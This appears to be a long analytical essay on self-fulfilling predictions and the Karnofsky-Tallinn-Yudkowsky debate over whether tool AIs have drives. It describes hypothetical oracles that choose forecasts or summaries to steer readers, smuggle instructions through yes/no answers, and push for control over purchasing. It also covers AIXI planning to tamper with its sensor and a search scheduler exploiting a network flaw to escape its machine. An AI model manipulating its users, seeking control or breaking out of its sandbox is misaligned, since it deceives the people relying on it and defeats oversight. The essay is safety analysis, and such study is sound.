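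Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into its error on present data and the change in error that comes from shifting the data. Learning reduces the error on present data, while what they call steering shifts the data to something easier to predict. Someone who sees only the final error rate can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

Developers often keep a model up to date by retraining it on fresh data. Suppose a newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts how many have runs, and publishes that fraction as its next forecast. Starting from 0, it publishes 0.10, then 0.18, then 0.244, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model when the model's effect on the data is weak enough relative to the shape of the error function. For squared error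 in this example, the condition is that the slope of the run frequency against the published forecast, which is 0.8, is below 1.

So retraining leads to the honest forecast with the worst score, whereas an oracle that chooses forecasts for their expected score picks one of the extremes. Checking the forecasts against events would not reveal how bad the honest forecast's score is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* proves more generally that a predictor can satisfy a very demanding test of calibration against the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible error after release.

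But retraining doesn't make the newspaper harmless. In the example with three honest forecasts, any starting point below 60% eventually leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. Whether the first guess was 59% or 61% would therefore determine what happens to most of the banks, even though nothing in the procedure compares one future with another.

### Accurate predictions with arbitrarily bad results

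In *Predicting perverse donors* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argued that a prediction can be correct once everyone knows it, yet have almost no connection with what would have happened if nobody had made it. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the charity to predict the donation. Whatever amount the charity names, the donor rewrites the cheque for one pound less, down to a minimum of £0, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

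A quirk of a penny leads to the same extremes as one of £100, and so does a different sum on the original cheque. If the charity meets such donors regularly and corrects its prediction each time, the repeated corrections move the prediction to the end of the range. Accepting less precise predictions doesn't restore the original million either, because if any prediction within £1 counts as correct, every figure from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies.

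Armstrong concedes that few real donors behave like this. Donations depend on budgets and deliberation, and self-fulfilling political predictions mostly change outcomes that were already close. He expects larger effects where a prediction gives people a new idea. In his example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner assumes it has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which then makes no profit. If it predicts $10 million, the owner cancels every project except the one gamble that could earn that much, and the money this frees makes the gamble succeed.

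His most exotic case is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when read as numbered letters of the alphabet, which is a hint to build a superintelligence that then arranges for exactly that profit. The predictor would only have to find that this number comes true once announced, even if it had no desire for a superintelligence.

A commenter objected that a simple predictor trained on past sequences would never find such answers, because nothing in its data resembles them. Armstrong agreed that a system with a long record of ordinary stock forecasts is unlikely to suddenly find a highly manipulative one. He worried that the system could gradually learn which ordinary predictions people tend to fulfil and become good at managing them. Whether that happens depends on how the system learns. The newspaper that republishes last year's frequency would drift to a fixed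 point, but it would never search for new ways to influence its readers.

### Predict-O-Matic, and whether the effect needs a goal

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a story about this disagreement, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A start-up is about to sell a machine that predicts everything, and an intern points out that its answers will shape events. The characters then argue about what the machine will do with that influence.

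The intern argues that any of several predictions may come true if the machine announces it, so the machine has to choose between futures. The intern therefore thinks the company should teach it human values so that it chooses well. The founder is horrified by this idea and insists that the machine will just give the answer with the lowest expected error. Although the founder considers this rule neutral, it determines whether the machine selects 0 or 1 in the bank-run example.

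According to the engineer, the machine maintains a model that assigns probabilities to events and reads its answers from that model, without calculating the effects of each possible answer. The engineer also raises the possibility that training a system to reduce error only by improving its predictions might reward it for making events harder to foresee.

The economist has a similar worry, which comes from comparing the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by correcting the price. Someone who can cause a bank run profits most when everybody else thinks it is unlikely. If parts of the machine compete in the same way, they could gain by causing events that only they expected. The mathematician replies that the training always adjusts the machine's outputs towards what people later observed, whereas reward training would favour whatever raised the score. The adjustments might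 settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, but they might also cycle or wander indefinitely.

Demski meant the ending partly to show that none of the characters was right. They disagree mostly about the learning process, and the bank-run example makes it easier to separate that process from the oracle's influence on readers.

A system that chooses 0 over 0.5 because it predicts how depositors will react must have a goal over outcomes. It must predict how each possible announcement would affect the bank and choose the one with the best expected score. To steer people deliberately towards easy questions, it must also have a goal that includes its score on later questions.

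A self-fulfilling prediction requires none of this. The newspaper arrives at one by copying frequencies. A person who tends to do what a predictor expects will also become more regular, the predictor will pick up the regularity, and its next predictions will make the person more regular still. This can happen without anyone trying to make the person predictable. The predictor also doesn't have to recognise itself as part of the world it predicts, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out in its title.

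Even the dishonest extreme forecasts can arise without the predictor having a goal. Suppose a company releases a thousand very simple programs, each in a different town, and each always announces one fixed probability of a bank run. After a few years, the company keeps the programs with the lowest error. These are mostly the ones that announced figures close to 0 or 1, because their announcements made the local banks more predictable. The company's selection has the same result as if the programs had compared outcomes, although none of them did.

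A comment in *predictors as agents*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, draws this contrast for training algorithms. An algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps the best performer would produce the effect. One that makes small adjustments to improve its predictions locally wouldn't necessarily do so. Hudson lists four ways in which performative behaviour could arise without any deliberate attempt to train it:

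- The model searches through possible predictions and picks one by its expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient adjustments selects between models, such as competition between companies.
- The model trains only on historical data, then generalises badly once it operates where it knows that it can influence the outcome.
- Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradients.

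The list describes possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. Experiments on whether training for prediction produces such behaviour come later.

### Can yes-or-no answers steer events?

A LessWrong commenter responding to the 2012 proposal by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sketched a proof that restricting an oracle's answers to "yes" and "no" would fail to limit its influence. In the sketch, a superintelligent oracle that maximises some function answers correctly for a long time to win people's trust, while it works out what they would have to do to maximise that function. Any finite set of instructions can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which anyone can recover by asking whether each digit in turn is 1. The oracle mixes the instructions into its answers, and eventually the humans carry them out without understanding their effects.

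Another reader wondered why anyone would ask such questions, let alone thousands in a row. Someone replied that a person who wanted a program for taking over the world could ask the oracle for it one digit at a time.

A series of n yes-or-no answers can take 2ⁿ forms, so twenty answers can pick out one of about a million messages. But this doesn't prove that the oracle can send a message of its own choosing. The questioner decides what each answer means, and an oracle asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" can't make "yes" stand for the seventh binary digit of a program. The questioner could ask for the digits directly, but a one-megabyte program has about eight million of them, and extracting it at one question a minute, day and night, would take about fifteen years.

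The assumption about the oracle's goal matters even more. The sketch gives the oracle a function to maximise that may have nothing to do with answering questions, which makes it closer to the boxed paperclip counter than to an oracle that wants to answer correctly. An oracle that only wanted to answer correctly would have no separate plan to advance through its answers. Every false answer it gave to influence people would set back its goal, unless it expected to make up the loss by answering more of the other questions correctly. The sketch also assumes that people trust the oracle, but they may stop acting on its answers after a few conspicuous mistakes.

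A weaker version of the claim survives all these doubts, because an oracle can affect the world without transmitting a program if people already act on its ordinary answers. If it is asked "Will this bank fail within a month?", simply answering "yes" could cause the failure. The influence depends less on the length of the answer than on what the question is about and how many people hear the answer. Another commenter proposed planning all the questions in advance, not showing the oracle how people react, and resetting it after each answer. That would make it hard for the oracle to steer people towards easier questions, but it wouldn't protect the bank if depositors still heard the answer.

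### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

If a forecast affects events only through people's response to it, people can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. But the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. More generally, if a forecast influences the outcome only through some intermediate variable, and nothing else links that variable to the outcome, then issuing the forecast doesn't change which forecasts conditional on that variable are correct.

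Even when a correct forecast is available, an oracle may have no reason to report it. Hudson illustrates this with an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that follows the chosen action, so scores closer to zero are better. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker takes A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but reports honestly on B, the decision-maker takes B and the expected score is −0.56. The forecaster gains by lying about A because the outcome of B is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker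 identifies and takes the best action.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each its own accuracy score minus the others' average. A forecaster now gains nothing by moving the decision-maker from A to B, because a more predictable outcome raises every forecaster's accuracy score equally. If one forecaster tells the same lie about A while the other is honest, a decision-maker who goes by the most favourable forecast for each action still takes A, and the liar expects to finish about 0.22 behind its rival. Hudson proves that under such a rule every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster would gain by changing alone) leads to the best action, with honest forecasts for that action. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to appear by accident.

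Hudson then trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became accurate about the actions they led the user to choose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. The objective also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. A version that drew two differing forecasts from one model did this faster than taking away the model's influence.

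Hudson's proofs assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work. Forecasters can also influence details that the options leave out. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still affect which dish the professor orders there. Hudson proposes splitting the options more finely and shows that an efficient search can handle very many of them. But this helps only with responses somebody has thought to list, and a public forecast of a bank run has thousands of readers, whose possible responses would be hard to list.

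Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result by proving that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even when the conditional target doesn't depend on the forecast. One of their remedies, designed for decisions, combines the decision-maker's own utility with a suitably scaled proper score. This rewards the forecaster for the result people want as well as for accuracy, but someone has to specify that utility, which is often the hardest part.

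Their other remedy scores a forecast by an unbiased estimate of how far it is from the distribution it produced. In the bank-run example, this means penalising only (q − p)² and dropping the term for uncertainty. Since p is 0.1 + 0.8q, the penalty becomes (0.1 − 0.2q)², which is zero only at q = 0.5. The honest forecast now scores best, and the oracle gains nothing by making the outcome more certain.

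One outcome is not enough to estimate that penalty. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages to exactly (q − p)². A newspaper that covers many similar banks could use this product, but not for a single run on a single bank. When several forecasts would each come true, such as 10%, 60% and 90%, all have a penalty of zero, so the score doesn't determine which of those futures the oracle's answer will bring about.

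## The 2012 tool proposal: can a program calculate a plan without wanting anything?

An oracle has reason to seek computers or influence its readers only if it chooses actions by comparing their results. Karnofsky thought that a tool would never choose this way. The idea first appears in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. A year later, Karnofsky (2012) used it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to object to the Institute's whole approach.

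Karnofsky thought prediction might develop the way arithmetic had. Once people understood how to add and multiply, they could write the procedure into a machine, which almost immediately outperformed them without ever changing its own code. Similarly, if researchers understood how people turn data into predictions, they could run the same method on faster hardware with far more data. His first sketch of such a program had two lines, one to calculate a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and one to print it.

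### The program line by line

On 18 May 2011 he sent Tallinn a fuller version in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It works like this:

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it. Karnofsky assumed that a human level of understanding would be enough for this.
2. It takes an action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. It predicts the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data. Karnofsky called this part `prediction_function`, and thought it was the only part that had to do anything beyond the abilities of people and computers at the time.
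4. It scores the predicted outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the highest so far, it stores the action as the new leader. It then goes back to step 2 and continues until it has tried the whole list.
6. It reports the leading action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a health officer asks a program how to prevent the most malaria cases with $1 million. The program predicts that bed nets would prevent 4,000 cases, spraying 2,500 and draining ponds 3,200, so its answer is bed nets. If the officer knows that the nets would arrive after the rainy season, she can add a deadline and run the program again.

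Karnofsky's 2012 article describes a tool and an agent as two-step processes with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects of A and other actions that score well. The agent carries out A. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose which second step to write. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson buzzed in and answered questions on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could instead have had it list its candidate answers with their scores.

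Karnofsky's standard example was Google Maps. A driver who dislikes the route it displays can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky conceded that someone could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as they could to any set of actions. But the program doesn't choose routes by maximizing such a function, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

The word "maximise" makes the definition of a tool easy to misread. A program that finds the tallest person on a list maximises height, but it doesn't make anyone taller. The malaria program picks the largest of three numbers and does nothing to increase it. For this reason Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting something. If he was right, the argument for seeking resources fails at its first premise, because the tool compares actions that a health officer could take but doesn't choose its own actions by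 their expected results.

In a part of the article reprinted for discussion in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky answered an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, who had argued that even a question answerer needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky's reason was that it has to plan what knowledge to acquire and pick good answers from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it ignored the ordinary software that already produces good answers without goals. He also objected that Omohundro's paper assumes the point in dispute by defining an artificial intelligence as something that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

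### Data the program doesn't have

Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a way of acting on the world. He replied that the tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting some and give its reasons. In the malaria example, the program might report that a survey of 500 households could change the ranking, because nobody knows how many homes already have nets. The officer then decides whether to pay for the survey.

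This answers the objection for the program he wrote down, since none of its lines fetches anything. He also allowed for a less strict version, in which builders could give the tool a few safe actions, such as queries to a Google service, and later let it skip human review for specific steps that had proved reliable. A tool that picks its own queries by how much they would improve its answer is choosing actions by their expected results, even if it has only a few to choose from. The argument about resources then applies to whatever actions are on the list, and how much it matters depends on who extends the list and how carefully.

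### An implicit goal of being right

Tallinn doubted that builders could cleanly separate programs that maximise something from programs that don't, partly because an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky said that people connected with the Singularity Institute had often made this argument to him, and that he could make sense of it only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. He sent Tallinn the pseudocode and asked which function worried him.

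Tallinn's phrase could describe two operations. Suppose a program assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to three candidate answers and prints the one with 0.7. It has maximised the probability of being right in the same way that the other program found the tallest person. A second program could predict how the world would change after it printed each answer, and print the answer most likely to be true after that change. The oracle that announces a 0% chance of a bank run because the announcement calms depositors works this way. Tallinn's objection is correct about this second program, and a builder who has only the English description can't tell which program it describes.

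The pseudocode leaves the same thing open. A commenter in the thread on Karnofsky's objection pointed out that `prediction_function` might predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or if the program gave that action as its answer. In the malaria example, suppose the ministry dislikes bed nets and has only a 30% chance of following advice to buy them, but a 90% chance of following advice to spray. If the function predicts the results of carrying out each action, the program still recommends nets, which would prevent 4,000 cases, compared with 2,500 for spraying. If it predicts the results of giving the advice, nets would prevent an expected 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,200 cases and spraying 0.9 × 2,500 = 2,250, so the program recommends spraying. It is then choosing its output by how readers will act on it, and if the list of actions included differently worded versions of the same advice,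 it would pick the most persuasive one.

The rest of the program is the same in both cases. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to manipulate its user is therefore true if the function assumes that people carry out the action, but false if the function predicts the effect of the output.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recommended a version of the safer reading in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* (2014). A tool that helps someone make paperclips should search for plans the person could carry out, not for text that would lead to paperclips once the person read it. The tool would then rank a plan that would produce many paperclips if followed above a persuasive plan that would produce fewer, even if the first plan sounds too terrible to follow. Users might still miss something perverse in the top-ranked plan, but the search would not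 have favoured plans that hide it.

One of her readers suggested doing this by asking the tool what some person could do to achieve an aim, and having it reason as if it had magical control over that person's decisions. Because the tool treats those decisions as given, it gains nothing by influencing them. The reader also warned that the "person" must never be the tool itself.

### Three scenarios for self-improvement

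Before the pseudocode, Tallinn had sorted limited oracles into three scenarios:

- The oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then not much more powerful than its makers, and no sudden takeoff follows.
- The oracle predicts the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and makes them in order to gain more power. This is the classic story of runaway self-improvement.
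- The oracle could work out improvements but refrains from making them. Tallinn at first attributed this to protective mechanisms that limit its resources or its ability to examine itself.

Karnofsky accepted the classification and placed his program in the third group, but he didn't see why it would need protective mechanisms. Tallinn then revised his wording so that the oracle might refrain from improving itself for any reason, including a lack of "drive" to do so. This was a significant concession, because it allowed that a program could be capable of redesigning itself and never do it.

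He still thought runaway self-improvement was more likely. He expected AI developers to use early versions of their system to build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own later versions. Karnofsky answered that a program can teach itself chess by trial and error because its programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn general intelligence that way. Otherwise, the developers would have to understand intelligence well enough to tell the program which changes to itself were improvements, and people who understood that much could build the tool directly.

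Karnofsky added that the human method of prediction came out of millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not easily repeat. A tool might therefore be able to design superweapons and cure diseases before it could identify a change to its own method that would improve its predictions in every field. Tallinn thought this overrated evolution, which had poor materials, selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking, and had produced human cognition only recently. A machine with different abilities would therefore probably find easy improvements. Karnofsky ended up giving a substantial probability to both possibilities.

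Most of this exchange is about how people will come to build powerful AI, and settling that question wouldn't show whether a finished tool has drives. But on 21 June Tallinn made one point about the program itself. He wrote that a machine at or above human level would certainly think of rewriting its own code, so someone had to explain why it would refrain. Karnofsky replied that no function in his outline could do the rewriting, so the program could suggest it but not carry it out.

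That is a correct reading of the pseudocode. The program could list "Rewrite `prediction_function`" as an action, give it the highest score and show it on the screen, but nothing more would happen until somebody typed in the change.

In 2012 Karnofsky added that builders could get a better tool by running one through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement. Whether the result is still a tool depends on how the process picks each new version. If it keeps whichever version predicts best, it might keep one that has started to fetch its own data, because the extra data improves its predictions. Somebody would have to check for this after each round.

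### The outer loop

Tallinn's objection about conversion does not depend on the AI improving itself. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle and carries out its answers. In his example, the program keeps querying the oracle for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, and sends them.

Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, though he wasn't sure that something limited to sending packets could accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He doubted many people would try it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about an owner who read the tool's plans for taking over the world and followed them. He thought even a greedy owner would have every reason to keep the tool as a tool, since an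 agent might not leave them in charge.

Tallinn argued that competition would push rival groups to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky replied in his article that a programmer who released an agent to win such a race would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals. He thought security measures against reckless people were a better response.

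Once someone adds the loop, the combined system chooses its packets by their expected results, and everything Omohundro wrote about agents may apply to it. But the calculation inside has not changed, so the objection shows that a tool is dangerous to have around, as Karnofsky had already said, and not that the tool has a drive to become anything else.

Stuart Armstrong described a less obvious way for a tool to become an agent. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he argued that almost any plan works better if the AI oversees it, so a tool will give high scores to plans that bring its users back for more advice. The AI itself may have no preferences, but its plans are biased towards using it in particular ways. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that a tool has to propose plans its owner has the resources to carry out, and that the tool is one of the most useful of those resources. For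 almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The conversion need not be an explicit step and could be a side effect of a complicated plan.

The health officer's program might calculate that fixed orders of bed nets would prevent 4,000 cases, but that placing new orders itself each week as outbreaks appeared would prevent 4,600. It would then recommend that she give it control of the purchasing account. Karnofsky's program would do this without any interest in its own future. It would recommend a rival company's software just as readily if that scored higher, and it would do nothing if the officer refused. But the recommendation would come from her most reliable adviser, which makes Karnofsky's remark that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the tool to the controls seem less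 convincing.

### What happens inside the prediction

On 24 June Tallinn listed three things he took Karnofsky to believe. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual task) would almost certainly be a tool, nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI, and its calculations would have no side effects, such as taking extra resources or giving manipulative answers. Tallinn put the probability of all this at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the list wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes.

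Only the side-effects claim is about drives. When asked which function worried him, Tallinn had named `prediction_function`. By June the two had agreed to assume that the tool could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams. Tallinn objected that this assumption made the function "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. Karnofsky answered that anyone who weighs several courses of action must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it. People do this all the time. He pictured the computer's version as a formula that takes an action and some data and produces a prediction, and he couldn't see how this would involve direct interference in the world.

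In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published in June 2012, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that the formula could be so simple. The pseudocode goes through every possible action, which no real program can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start with a standard method called A*, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route. If that is too slow, a programmer can use weighted A*, which relies more heavily on the estimate. This is usually faster, but it guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the shortest. With a factor of 1.5, a program might send someone 150 km when a 100 km route exists.

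For harder problems there may be no good estimate. His example was Rubik's Cube. A player can turn any of six faces in three ways, which gives 18 possible moves at each step and about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. The result of any one sequence is easy to calculate, but nobody can tell by looking at two positions how many moves apart they are. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even that program doesn't always find the shortest solution.

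He concluded that a tool's answer will depend on which answers its search method can easily generate, as well as on what the user asked for. He also concluded that for problems people can't yet solve, the tool may have to do original research and write new programs, as the researchers did for the cube. Copying the human method of prediction onto faster hardware would not be enough, because nobody can find a 20-move solution using the brain's native planning ability. People managed it by studying the structure of the problem and inventing an algorithm that works unlike the brain's own planning.

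The dependence on the search method makes a tool harder to build and its answers harder to trust, but it doesn't give the tool a motive. For example, a route planner can miss the shortest road without preferring the longer one.

Research is a harder case, because the program has to decide which experiments to run, which sub-problems to try first and which programs to write. It presumably decides by what it expects to learn, so it is already choosing its own actions by their expected results during the calculation step, before it displays any output. This supplies the content that Karnofsky had found missing from Yudkowsky's earlier claim that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think.

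The choices may still be harmless. A chess program decides which lines of play to examine more deeply, but it can't choose to buy a second computer, because its only options are lines of play. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article compared such a program, limited to a fixed algorithm and a board, with a system that generates new ideas and writes programs for internal experiments, which the commenter thought would be much more effective and potentially much riskier. A program that can write and run any code on its machine has options that the chess program lacks, and some of them may let it reach other computers.

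### AIXI in tool mode

To make the discussion more exact, Karnofsky turned to AIXI in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. Suppose only two programs fit the observations, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one gets four times the weight. If it predicts that the next input will be a 1 and the longer one predicts a 0, AIXI gives the 1 a probability of 0.8. AIXI combines the predictions of all the programs in this way and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is one of its inputs. The full calculation would require unlimited computing power.

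Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for specifying AIXI so clearly that its dangers could be read off the equations. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Karnofsky asked what would happen if someone had an efficient approximation of AIXI and ran it as a tool. He proposed the following procedure:

1. Write a program that calculates the best policy by Hutter's equation, prints it in a readable form and answers questions about its effects. Fixed methods do the printing and answering, with no utility function behind them, and the program can't carry out the policy.
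2. Examine the policy. If it looks destructive, adjust the program, for instance by changing the utility function, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
3. Carry out the policy by some other means.
4. Repeat the examination and execution until the program reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

Karnofsky thought this would be better than developing a theory of safe goals in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

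Yudkowsky replied that the first step would fail. The programs inside AIXI might model the universe as atoms, quantum fields or something no human has thought of, and a single prediction might combine many such models. Users can recognise only the predicted string of 0s and 1s at the end. AIXI's plans are also just sequences of output signals, containing no description of roads or bed nets that a printing method could display.

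He also pointed out that AIXI's utility function covers only its inputs, so its user can't ask for fewer cases of malaria, only for an input that reports fewer cases. He illustrated the unsolved problem with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can form travelling patterns called gliders. As of 2012, nobody knew how to specify a program that would aim to make gliders, whatever concepts it used to model the grid, rather than to get a sensor reading that indicates them.

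This gives an agent a drive to tamper with the sensor. In tool mode, AIXI would only print a plan for doing so. The health officer would receive a long list of signals to send, some of which might falsify the clinics' reports. Following the plan could harm her, and she couldn't find the harmful part by reading it. That is a serious failure of the proposal, but the program still isn't trying to get her to follow the plan.

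Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and wasn't recommending it as a design. He thought software developers had faced both of Yudkowsky's problems many times. Google Maps, for example, works from limited inputs, and its raw calculations would mean nothing to him. Yet it correctly predicts that certain directions will get him from one place to another, and the route map helps him understand why. He asked why general AI should be different.

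Yudkowsky gave the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily find out why it recommended a particular film. He also objected to arguing from Google Maps at all. He called such disputes "reference class tennis", in which each person treats a favourite comparison as the only relevant one. Karnofsky said his intuition was that the Netflix team had good interfaces for understanding their system, and asked for detailed examples of software that people couldn't develop as a tool. Someone suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, where developers try to prove that the code is sound before running it.

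Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky settled the matter, but the examples suggest where Karnofsky's comparison holds. Google Maps can display a route because its programmers built it out of roads and junctions, so every number in its calculation refers to something a driver could recognise. Nobody assigned such meanings to the parts of AIXI's models. An interface is much easier to provide when people choose the concepts than when the machine finds its own. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI designs understandable to programmers, and guessed that this might account for 30% of the total difficulty. That guess, like the rest of the dispute over interfaces, concerns how hard it is to see what a tool is doing. It doesn't settle whether the tool has drives, though users would have more trouble finding out if they couldn't read the program.

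### When the search itself is powerful

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a tool as a system not designed for goal-directed behaviour, but argues that it could still behave like an agent. He expects that any tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent would need very powerful search processes, and argues that both the results and the search itself could be dangerous.

A powerful search for a plan that meets a formal criterion may find one that meets it in an unintended and harmful way. If the health officer's criterion is the number of malaria cases in the district, a plan that removes everyone from the district scores perfectly. She would notice that flaw, but she might miss a similar one in a plan with ten thousand steps. Such a plan can do great damage once people act on it, but a program with no goals could produce it simply because the question was badly stated.

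Bostrom's other point, which does bear on drives, is that a sophisticated search may include secondary planning about how to carry out the search, and this planning might find dangerous methods. Suppose the officer gives her program one hour, and a scheduler inside it decides how to use the time. The scheduler's choices count as good if the leading plan at the end of the hour has a high score. If the scheduler can only divide the hour between three search methods, it will do just that. If it can write and run any code, the best use of the first ten minutes might be to exploit a flaw in the network and run the search on a thousand other computers. The program would still print a plan and stop, as Karnofsky specified, but it would have broken out of its machine first.

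So we can't tell from the last line of a program alone whether the program has instrumental drives. We also need to know what the calculation can do while it runs, and whether any part of it chooses among those options by their results. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing removes these drives only if the calculation can't affect the outside world, or never selects its own steps based on such effects. Bostrom concluded that if a tool's search is likely to produce agent-like behaviour by accident, it would be better to design an agent from the start, because the programmers could then see more easily what determines its output.

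Grace questioned whether an intelligent tool has to be a search process. She described a tool that takes a description of someone's plan and lists the main consequences. A good list is unlikely to arise by chance, so producing one fits the idea that intelligence means hitting a small target in a large space. But the tool would select its outputs for how accurately they describe the consequences, not for their effect on the world. It might not even compare candidates, and could instead turn the input directly into an answer through some complicated calculation. Such a tool could be very capable without containing anything like the scheduler.

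One of her readers suggested that the danger depends on whether people can follow the search. Someone who pauses a general-purpose constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions) can examine its state and predict exactly what it will do next, even though they can't predict the final result. The reader was confident that no agent would appear inside such a program, but less confident about searches that use neural networks. Another reader had found the idea of an AI without goals very attractive until Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, persuaded them that people might try to write one and fail. That would be a very odd bug in ordinary software, but it is easier to imagine when a training process, not a programmer, produces the calculation.

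## Explaining the plan: when a report becomes a means of influence

Karnofsky's pseudocode ends with an instruction to report the leading plan to the user. In the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he saw no reason to expect this report to be deceptive.

He was right about Google Maps, which draws every route by the same fixed method. No such method exists for presenting a plan to cure a disease. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong expected the most efficient plan to be a long series of instructions, such as implementing a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. A person or part of the program has to condense it.

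Suppose the plan has 10,000 steps and the user will read ten. There are about 10³³ ways to choose ten steps, and each gives a true but incomplete summary. Most would be useless, and many would leave out the one step the user would have objected to. The program needs a standard for choosing among them. If that standard depends on what happens after someone reads the summary, the program is choosing its output based on the effects that output will have, even if it didn't do so when calculating the plan.

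Displaying the whole calculation doesn't help much. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose only full justification for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. He also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, and wrote that people couldn't verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein to check, but it would then be carrying out part of the plan before knowing whether to trust it.

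In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the planning researchers Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati write that an explanation "cannot be a soliloquy" and has to take account of what the reader believes and expects of the planner. An engineer and a mayor, for example, need different explanations of the same bridge plan. So a program that explains its plans well probably contains a model of its reader, which it could also use to persuade that reader.

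### What makes one report better than another?

An obvious standard is that the user should end up with true beliefs about what the plan will do. Yudkowsky roughly translated this as a requirement that the program increase the correspondence between the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences and reality. But a report can meet this requirement by changing the facts to match the beliefs as well as by correcting the beliefs, as when a forecast of a bank run causes the run.

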